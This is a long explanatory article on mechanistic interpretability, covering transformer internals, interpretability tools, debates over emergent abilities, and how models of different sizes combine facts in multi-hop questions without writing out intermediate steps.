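# Mechanisms in large language models with no counterpart in small models

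## What small and large models are, and how their inner workings are studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. To generate text, they have the model pick a next piece, add it to the text and repeat. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out afterwards what computation those numbers perform, and the field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word mechanism for whatever organisation of internal values and operations produces a particular behaviour.

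Larger models do things that smaller ones do badly or not at all. They combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, keep track of who owns what in a long text, have a rhyme word ready before writing the line that ends in it and, after further training, abandon reasoning that is going wrong. In some cases, the larger model has a mechanism that the smaller one lacks. In others, the smaller model has a weaker version of the same mechanism or reaches the same answer by another route, or nobody has studied its inner workings.

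### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer adds to the vector at each token position, so the vector after any layer equals the original plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

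Each layer makes its additions through a set of attention heads and then a feed-forward layer. With h for the residual stream:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds information from those positions to the current residual stream in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward layer operates on one position at a time. It expands the vector (to four times its length in GPT-2 small), applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Roughly, as Barez and colleagues put it, attention routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers transform it and retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score,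 or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a text. They change with each input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

Parameter count follows from these dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the heads and the feed-forward layer together need about 12 × 768² parameters per layer, or 7.1 million, which makes 85 million for the whole stack. Nearly all the rest of the model's 124 million parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Early circuit studies used models of this size, including the study that traced how a model picks the right name in a sentence with two names. Kimi K3, which its developer Kimi introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 22,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. The difference in computation is smaller, because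 K3 sends each token through only a few of its 896 specialised feed-forward blocks. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, about 840 times GPT-2 small's total.

Researchers have no agreed boundary between small and large models. They usually call a model small if it has fewer than about 3 billion parameters, but they also use the term for a transformer trained from scratch on a single task, so a finding about "small models" is hard to interpret without the parameter count.

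### The tools, on one example

If a model continues "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris", a researcher might suspect that it retrieved the city at the word "Tower", several tokens before it had to output the answer.

A probe is the easiest way to check what information a model's activations contain. For example, a researcher collects the activations at the last token of many landmark names, labels each with the landmark's city, and trains a simple classifier to predict the city from the activations. If the classifier also succeeds on landmarks outside its training set, information about the city is present at that position.

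A probe can show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Another probe might well recover from the same activations that the tower is made of iron, though the answer "Paris" does not depend on that fact. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can carry information that no later layer uses, such as residue from earlier processing. A sufficiently powerful probe can also compute the property itself from other cues. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. A small difference means that the probe's success came more from the classifier than from the model. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it may take a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

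Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum stands in the city of" and saves the activation at the end of "Colosseum" in some layer, then runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence with the saved activation in place of the corresponding one. Let M be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is M in the normal run minus M in the patched run. If the effect is large and the model now answers "Rome", the activation at that layer and position carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions shows where the model carries this information.

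Such a map does not show how the model computed the information at each place. The result also depends on the choice of the second sentence. The Colosseum differs from the Eiffel Tower in country, age and building material as well as in city, so a researcher who wants to isolate the city needs many sentence pairs that differ in little else.

Ablation removes a part of the model instead of swapping its contents. The researcher sets the output of one attention head, for example, to zero or to its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still outputs "Paris". If it doesn't, the model needed the head. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the head normally plays no part, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and other components can make up for the loss.

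Researchers use the same interventions to test a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails, and they disrupt everything outside it to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. Few circuits are compact and also pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

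Researchers use a steering vector to test whether a direction in activation space influences a model's output. They average the activations over sentences about Rome, subtract the average over sentences about Paris, multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence. If "Rome" becomes more likely, the direction influences the answer. However, it may do so through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, and a vector that works on one task or model can fail on another.

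Transcoders rely less than these methods on a hypothesis about what to look for. A transcoder is a separate, much wider network that researchers train to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero for any given text. Single neurons in the original model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas many of the transcoder's units correspond to an identifiable concept, or feature. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, researchers might find features for the tower, for Paris and for an expected city name. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The result is a feature circuit for that sentence, which they can check by suppressing a feature in the original model.

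The weakness of this method is that the circuit strictly describes the substitute model rather than the original. In one case, researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer transformer with cross-layer transcoders, a type of transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can restore an exact match for a single prompt, but only by fixing the attention weights from the original run and adding correction terms for the remaining error. Because the attention weights are fixed, the circuit does not explain why a head attended where it did.

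Comparing models of different sizes also takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues give the parameter count of a full set of cross-layer transcoders as ½·e·d²·(L² + 3L), where d is the width of the residual stream, L is the number of layers and e is how many times wider the transcoder is than the residual stream. With e = 32, a set for GPT-2 small has 1.7 billion parameters, nearly fourteen times as many as the model itself. Training the set for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, took about 3,844 GPU-hours. Few groups have the compute to do this for a large model, and hardly anyone repeats a study at five sizes. Many claims that a mechanism is special to large models are therefore based on a study of one large model, without a search for the mechanism in a small one.

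### Three senses of "no counterpart"

When comparing models of different sizes, a counterpart is a mechanism in the smaller model that does the same job by the same steps. Showing this requires interventions, not just similar outputs. A small model can lack a counterpart in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

A small model may lack the behaviour. A test score is enough to establish this for the prompts and the copy of the model tested, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

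A small model may lack a mechanism found in a larger one even when both show the same behaviour, for instance when the small model has memorised answers that the larger one computes. Absence is hard to demonstrate, because a search may fail when the tools are poor. A clear case is the completion of repeated sequences. After A B C A B, many models predict C. In a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, a head in the first layer adds to each position information about the token before it, so the position of C also holds information about B. A head in the second layer, the induction head, matches the current B against that information and copies C. The circuit needs two successive steps of attention, which a one-layer model does not have, and one-layer models never develop the ability to use earlier context in this way. Barez and colleagues recount that one-layer models did acquire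 the ability when researchers built the previous-token step into the architecture, which is far stronger evidence that the step had been missing than a failed search would be.

A small model may also have the mechanism too weakly for the behaviour to show. The standard example is small networks that learn modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They memorise their training examples early and stay near chance on new ones for a long time, then improve sharply. Measurements inside these networks show that the general-purpose circuit grows gradually while accuracy on new examples is still near chance, so tests of the answers alone would miss it at that stage.

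The categories can overlap. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an example in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They located the first checkpoint at which a model could continue a repeated number sequence, recorded its attention patterns on the test prompt, and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, which could not do the task. Patching up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore lacked both the behaviour and the attention patterns, but the rest of the machinery needed for the task already worked.

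### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2022 researchers began to use the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that large models have, small models lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from small models. In 2023 *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, offered a less dramatic explanation. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model earns a point only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its expected score is p⁵.

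| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

If an answer counts as correct only when all five of its tokens are right, a model family whose per-token accuracy p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 seems to go from incapable to competent, although the number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at every step. Small test sets make the change look even more sudden. At p = 0.3 the expected score is 0.24%, so a model will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

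Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, but the approximation fitted their results for OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance. In published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

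Averaging can create a similar illusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark on which performance worsens on easy items while improving on hard ones, so the total score stays flat and then suddenly rises.

The warning has held up, but it does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their prediction error in pretraining and found that performance on two multiple-choice examinations rose sharply once that error fell below a threshold. The sharp rise remained when performance was measured by the probability of the correct choice, which has no cut-off. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that performance on modular arithmetic and some translation tasks is discontinuous under any metric.

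In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small transformers on addition. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which fixes their starting values and the order of the data. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the copies split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not, and the split persisted under a continuous error measure. The successful group appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two heads per layer, but it was small at first and its share grew gradually with model size. A researcher who trains one model per size will therefore see a sudden jump around the size at which most copies start to succeed, which is well above the size at which the task first becomes learnable.

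Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after reinitialising part of it with 80 different seeds and training it further on a mixture containing 10% examination questions. Copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, while copies of the 1.5-billion version reliably reached at least the level of guessing. The groups differed largely in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. A real jump in scores on such an examination can therefore have little to do with knowledge or reasoning, and this may apply to part of the 2024 result.

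Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds at each size. All copies with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned the repetition task, and the larger models learned it sooner on average. At the smaller sizes, down to 14 million parameters, some copies learned it and others never did, so one failed copy of a 70-million-parameter model would have been poor evidence that models of that size cannot do the task. In the copies that learned it, the probability of the right token stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, together with the attention patterns, so the scoring rule cannot explain why the change was abrupt. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which of the many reported jumps in behaviour go with a change of mechanism.

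## How a model combines two facts without writing out the steps

Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact lookup a hop. Texas, which joins the two lookups but doesn't appear in the prompt, is the bridge entity. Many language models continue with "Austin" without writing "Texas" first. The same output could come from latent reasoning, in which the model represents Texas in its activations and uses it to reach Austin, or from a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin learned from the training text.

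In the simplest account of the latent route, early layers add information about Texas to the residual stream at the position of "Dallas". Attention heads in the middle layers copy it to the last position, where the model produces the next word, and later layers look up the capital of Texas there. There is strong evidence that models work out that Dallas is in Texas and use that fact, but the evidence about where and when they find the capital is weaker, and some of it contradicts this account.

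### The Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question. Anthropic released this production model in October 2024 without giving its parameter count. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, traced which features contributed to the answer "Austin", and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

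In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas features and the capital-promoting features raise the score of "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-promoting features changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the capital-promoting features weakened and the Texas features changed little. Suppressing the capital-promoting features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

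In their most informative experiment, the researchers swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same question about Oakland and identified the features that represented California. Then they reran the Dallas question, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must be able to take a state from these features and find its capital. The same kind of swap worked for places that are not US states, although some of these needed a stronger intervention.

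The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, which bypass Texas. A model can develop such a shortcut if the first entity and the answer often occur together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such shortcuts from their tests in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both routes make "Austin" more likely. The swap cannot show how much each route contributes in a normal run, because a strong California signal may override a shortcut that usually contributes substantially.

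Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Their circuit, like other transcoder circuits, doesn't explain how attention carries information about Texas from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Similar circuits do appear in other models. *ADAG* (2026) maps how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question, and finds many additional groups of neurons that relate to other states and their capitals but hardly affect the output. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

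### How often models use the bridge

A circuit for one question is weak evidence of how common the mechanism is. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used 45,595 prompts, covering 52 types of fact combination, to test the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. One of the prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

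The researchers tested the two hops separately. For the first hop, they took the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer, a technique called the logit lens. They used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score, R. They then compared R for this prompt with R for a prompt about the singer of "Thriller", and separately with R for a prompt about a plagiarist of "Superstition". By chance, the original prompt would score higher in each comparison half the time.

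For the second hop, they asked whether the model uses what it recalls. Let p₂ be the model's next-word probabilities for the two-hop prompt and p₁ those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With H for cross-entropy, which is larger the more two distributions differ, they defined a consistency score:

C = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

They then nudged the activation x in the direction that raises recall fastest, x + α∇R(x), and checked whether C began to rise as α increased from zero. A rise meant that stronger recall of Stevie Wonder moved the model's answer towards the one it gives when the prompt names him. The chance rate is again one half.

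| Share of prompts, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the bridge is higher than with another first entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall of the bridge is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising recall makes the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Therefore, only the first hop strengthened with model size. For the 7B model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt at most 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This share did not grow with model size when the first entity was changed, but it rose modestly when the relation was changed, from 38% at 7B to 43% at 70B.

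The results vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues say in their summary that models use the two-hop pathway in more than 80% of prompts for certain types. However, their threshold for the two hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and at most 12 of the 52 types passed it in any one model. One type that passed in all three models asks for the national anthem of the country led by a named president. It reached 82% in the 13B model and between 66% and 74% in the other two.

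These tests count how often an effect has the right sign, regardless of its size, and they intervene at a single layer. A model that spreads its use of the bridge over many layers could therefore score poorly. Because the flat result for the second hop comes from three LLaMA-2 models under a narrow test, it doesn't establish that larger models in general are no better at using a bridge. It did lead researchers to examine what happens after the model recalls the bridge.

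### Why the bridge can arrive too late

A transformer processes each token once, from the bottom layer to the top. Suppose the weights that turn "Texas" into "Austin" are in layers 8 to 15. If the question contains the word "Texas", that information passes through all of those layers. If the model has to work out "Texas" first and finishes in layer 18, layers 8 to 15 have already run. The model would then fail to combine the two facts even though its weights store both, unless the second fact were also stored in a later layer. Writing "Texas" down removes the problem, because the word then enters at the bottom layer as a new token.

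Training can leave a model's later layers unable to look up the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and found that its upper layers learned only to output facts that the lower layers had already retrieved.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this failure in six pretrained models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge and Yoko Ono as the answer. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" when they removed either "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared questions that a model got right with those it got wrong despite answering both single hops correctly.

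The researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into an unrelated prompt of names followed by short descriptions and lets the model continue. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation carried information about him. In questions that the models answered correctly, John Lennon typically became readable at the end of "Imagine" several layers before Yoko Ono did at the last position.

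| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Answer first readable, right answers | Failures that back-patching can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
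| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

The middle columns give average layer numbers for cases where decoding succeeded. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of "Imagine" to the last position, seven layers at a time. They combined this with two ways of reading the last position and found signs that information passed between the two positions in 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

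If models fail because the bridge appears too late, it should appear in later layers when they answer incorrectly than when they answer correctly. It appeared three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B and two layers later in LLaMA 3 70B. The difference was negligible in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

The more direct test is back-patching, shown in the last column of the table. Biran and colleagues saved an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and reran the model from there, so that the partly finished computation went through the layers in between a second time. At least one back-patch produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and on whether they patched the end of "Imagine" or the last position.

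That recovery rate is an upper limit on what extra passes might achieve. A failure counted as fixable if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs. As Biran and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knew in advance which pair to use. The rate still shows that many failures are not due to missing knowledge, because the model could reach the answer with its existing weights when the same information passed through them in a different order.

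### When the bridge drowns out the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) offers a different explanation for some of the failures. Its prompts put the relations in the opposite order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Mozart's mother was Maria, and her spouse was Leopold.

Their method, logit flow, assigns credit for a prediction to individual neurons. If h is the residual stream before a neuron contributes its vector v, the neuron's importance for a word s is:

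log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

This finds neurons in later layers that raise the word's probability directly. To find earlier neurons that affect it indirectly, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each one activates the 300 most important units in the attention heads.

In LLaMA 2 7B, they found that looking up a single fact, such as the name of Mozart's mother, has four stages. First, feed-forward layers at "Mozart" enrich the representation of the name. Second, attention extracts a range of facts about him, including both of his parents' names. Third, feed-forward layers at "mother" and at the last position combine those facts with the relation. Fourth, attention and feed-forward layers extract the answer, "Maria". The facts about a person are mostly in layers 7 to 20, and the step that selects one is in layers 20 to 31.

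Yu and colleagues next took 568 two-hop questions in which all the entities are people, and compared the right answer with two wrong ones. The model favoured the right answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases and the bridge (Maria) in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the bridge and favoured the first person's spouse (Mozart's wife, Constanze).

The model often wrongly answers with the bridge because a transformer processes each word without access to later ones. At the word "mother", the activations are identical whether the sentence continues "is" or "'s spouse is", so the upper layers there prepare "Maria" in both cases. When the model fails, the last position picks up this information at around layer 28. The three or so remaining layers raise the probability of "Leopold", but the copied information raises "Maria" more. This only partly agrees with the account of Biran and colleagues.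 The bridge does arrive late, but the late layers hold some of the second fact, and the error occurs because the bridge ends up more probable than the answer.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues added a component that lets an early layer, on a second pass through the model, attend to later-layer activations from the first pass. With this component at layer 6 and the original weights frozen, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of the gain may come from training on the task, since they trained the new component but compared it with the original model without such training. On arithmetic problems, however, the same training helped less and less as they moved the component from layer 6 to higher layers, as one would expect if giving early layers access to later-layer information matters.

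### Answers that appear before their bridges

Both accounts assume that a model resolves the hops in order as it moves up through the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions that GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. If a model works through the hops in sequence, the first bridge should become readable before the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, this became less true as the chains got longer.

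| Hops | First bridge readable at the first entity (average layer) | Answer readable at the last position (average layer) | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions in which both entities were readable: 258 with two hops, 185 with three and 116 with four.

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall and extract instead of stepping from fact to fact. In their account, early feed-forward layers bring up many related facts at once, with varying strength and at several positions in the question. The word "capital" near the name of a city may already make some capitals more likely. Attention in deeper layers then picks out the fact that best fits. The probability of an answer is a sum over routes:

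P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

On one account, a model can answer a two-hop question either by going through each bridge in turn or by direct recall, and the process looks sequential because the step-by-step route happens to be the most probable. Back-patching, which feeds late activations into early layers, works on this account because it strengthens the early recall of facts from later hops. Back-patching would also help if the model were strictly sequential, so the experiment doesn't show which account is right.

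The measurements are less decisive than the name "inversion" suggests. Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, and common names such as countries can turn up by accident. This especially affects a measure based on the earliest layer with a hit, because one accidental hit can change the result. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question, the gap between bridge and answer in four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2, or to 0.8 with another version of the filter. In GPT-J, the first bridge in four-hop questions became readable before the answer on average, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5.

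Even when an answer is readable early, the model may not use it early. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues replaced activations in a normal run with activations from a run with noise added to the first entity. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few positions lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the first entity's position did. Disturbing those layers had much less effect in Llama 3 8B, so the early answer seems to have little influence in the model with the clearest inversions.

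### What survives of the simple picture

Experiments that change the bridge, and do not just read it, give the firmest answers. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the Dallas question and others like it on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google. For each layer they worked out which direction in the activations tends, on average over many texts, to make the model produce a given word later. With d₁ for the Texas direction and d₂ for the California direction, both of length 1, they edited the activation h as follows:

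h′ = h − (h·d₁)d₁ + s|h·d₁|d₂

This edit removes the part of h that points towards Texas and adds s times as much in the direction of California. At "Dallas" in layer 21, with s = 4, it changed the model's answer from Austin, at 92% probability, to Sacramento, at 89%. Across the questions about cities, swapping the state or country at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time. Together with the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these results are strong evidence that models work out the bridge and depend on it, at least for well-known places.

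The evidence is weaker for the claim that a model carries the bridge to the last position and looks up the capital there. Zahedi and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B does not use "Texas" at the last position, although it is readable there in layer 25, shortly before "Austin" replaces it. This result is not conclusive by itself, because their edit can miss information that a model holds in another form, as it did when they tried to swap ordinary words in antonym and translation tasks. But the averages that Biran and colleagues report also count against the claim. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the answer became readable at the last position before the bridge did, by almost five layers in the 70B model. If the models looked up the answer from the bridge at that position, the bridge should become readable first.

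Word order may be the reason. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the word "Dallas" comes after both relations, so the model can start looking for the capital at that position and pass on something closer to "Austin" than to "Texas". In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", "mother" comes before "spouse", so the model has to do the second lookup at a later position. Both prompts require the same kind of reasoning, but the model may well use different positions and layers for each.

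A model can also answer some two-step questions without first finding the intermediate answer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on a range of tasks it could solve. When the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. The model tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives a close approximation of the answer's representation. The closeness of this approximation accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate answer showed up. Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so skipping it does not necessarily make the model less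 accurate.

In two-hop questions, models do represent the bridge and often need it to answer. The bridge usually forms before the answer, but the second lookup has no fixed place. There is little evidence that models work through three or four hops in a strict sequence across the layers. Liu and colleagues added noise to activations but did not replace one bridge with another. A direct test of whether a model follows the whole chain would be to swap the second bridge in a four-hop question and check whether the later bridges and the answer change to match.

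## How many hidden steps models of different sizes can take

The obvious way to count the hops a model can take without writing anything down is to ask it longer and longer chains of questions until it starts to fail. Studies that do this have both overcounted and undercounted. The count will be too high if the model has memorised a link between the first entity and the answer, or has guessed a common answer. It will be too low if the questions depend on facts that the model learned in an unusual way.

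### Memorised pairs and invented facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who tried to exclude shortcuts from their tests, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could also reach that answer because Johansson is American. They therefore dropped questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, using large public collections of text as a guide. They also removed questions in which part of a name gives the answer away, and questions that a model could get right by guessing a frequent answer. Finally, they counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts:

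latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly ÷ two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

On the questions left after filtering, the best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year. A single score for "two-hop reasoning" therefore depends heavily on which kinds of question the test includes. The filter is also imperfect because developers of the strongest models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot check which names appear together in it.

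Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (revised November 2025), they trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, such as who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. No text in the original training data could link a fictional person to their spouse's birthplace, so a model that correctly answered where a person's spouse was born must have combined the facts itself.

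The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance if the two facts had come from separate documents. The probabilities they gave the right answers were also at chance level, so the accuracy score had not missed a weak ability. They did succeed when both facts had appeared in the same document, and they could also combine an invented fact with a natural one learned in pretraining.

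The mixed case is firm proof that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, which makes the failure with two invented facts hard to interpret. A natural fact appears in many documents and wordings during pretraining, whereas later training adds an invented fact quickly, perhaps in a form that a second lookup cannot use. Balesni and colleagues warn against treating such failures as a limit on what models can do, and say it is unclear how the ability changes with model size.

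### Chains of natural facts

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a set of questions that combine real-world facts unlikely to appear in the same text. One example asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth state to join the US, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

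GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better, particularly when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which are text with no useful content.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
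| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper fall than a fixed failure rate per hop would produce. If Gemini 3 Pro completed each hop after the first with probability 0.6, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, which is close to its actual score, but it would also get 22% of four-hop questions right, far more than it did. One possible reason is that the model runs out of layers, although the four-hop questions also combine different facts.

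Gemini's scores are somewhat less certain than the other models'. Google does not let users turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply in advance and counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning. If the model sometimes reasoned in text that the interface did not return, its scores are too high.

Filler helps even though it contains no information about the question. The model runs all its layers at each extra token, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones, so filler allows more computation in parallel. It does not lengthen the longest sequence of layers that information can pass through before the answer, because the filler is fixed in advance and the top layer's output is not fed back into the bottom layer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler, probably because the whole question is already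 available when the model processes the second copy. In the first copy, the word order determines whether the model processes "Tesla" before or after the relation.

Greenblatt also tested whether models struggle with chaining the hops or with recalling the facts. The prompt included a table of all possible entries for each hop, so the model only had to match text. With repeats, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It could follow a longer chain than its scores on natural facts suggest, and the hard part was recalling each fact from its weights. Scores also depend on how well known the facts are. Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52% on a subset of facts that Greenblatt expected to be more prominent in a model's memory.

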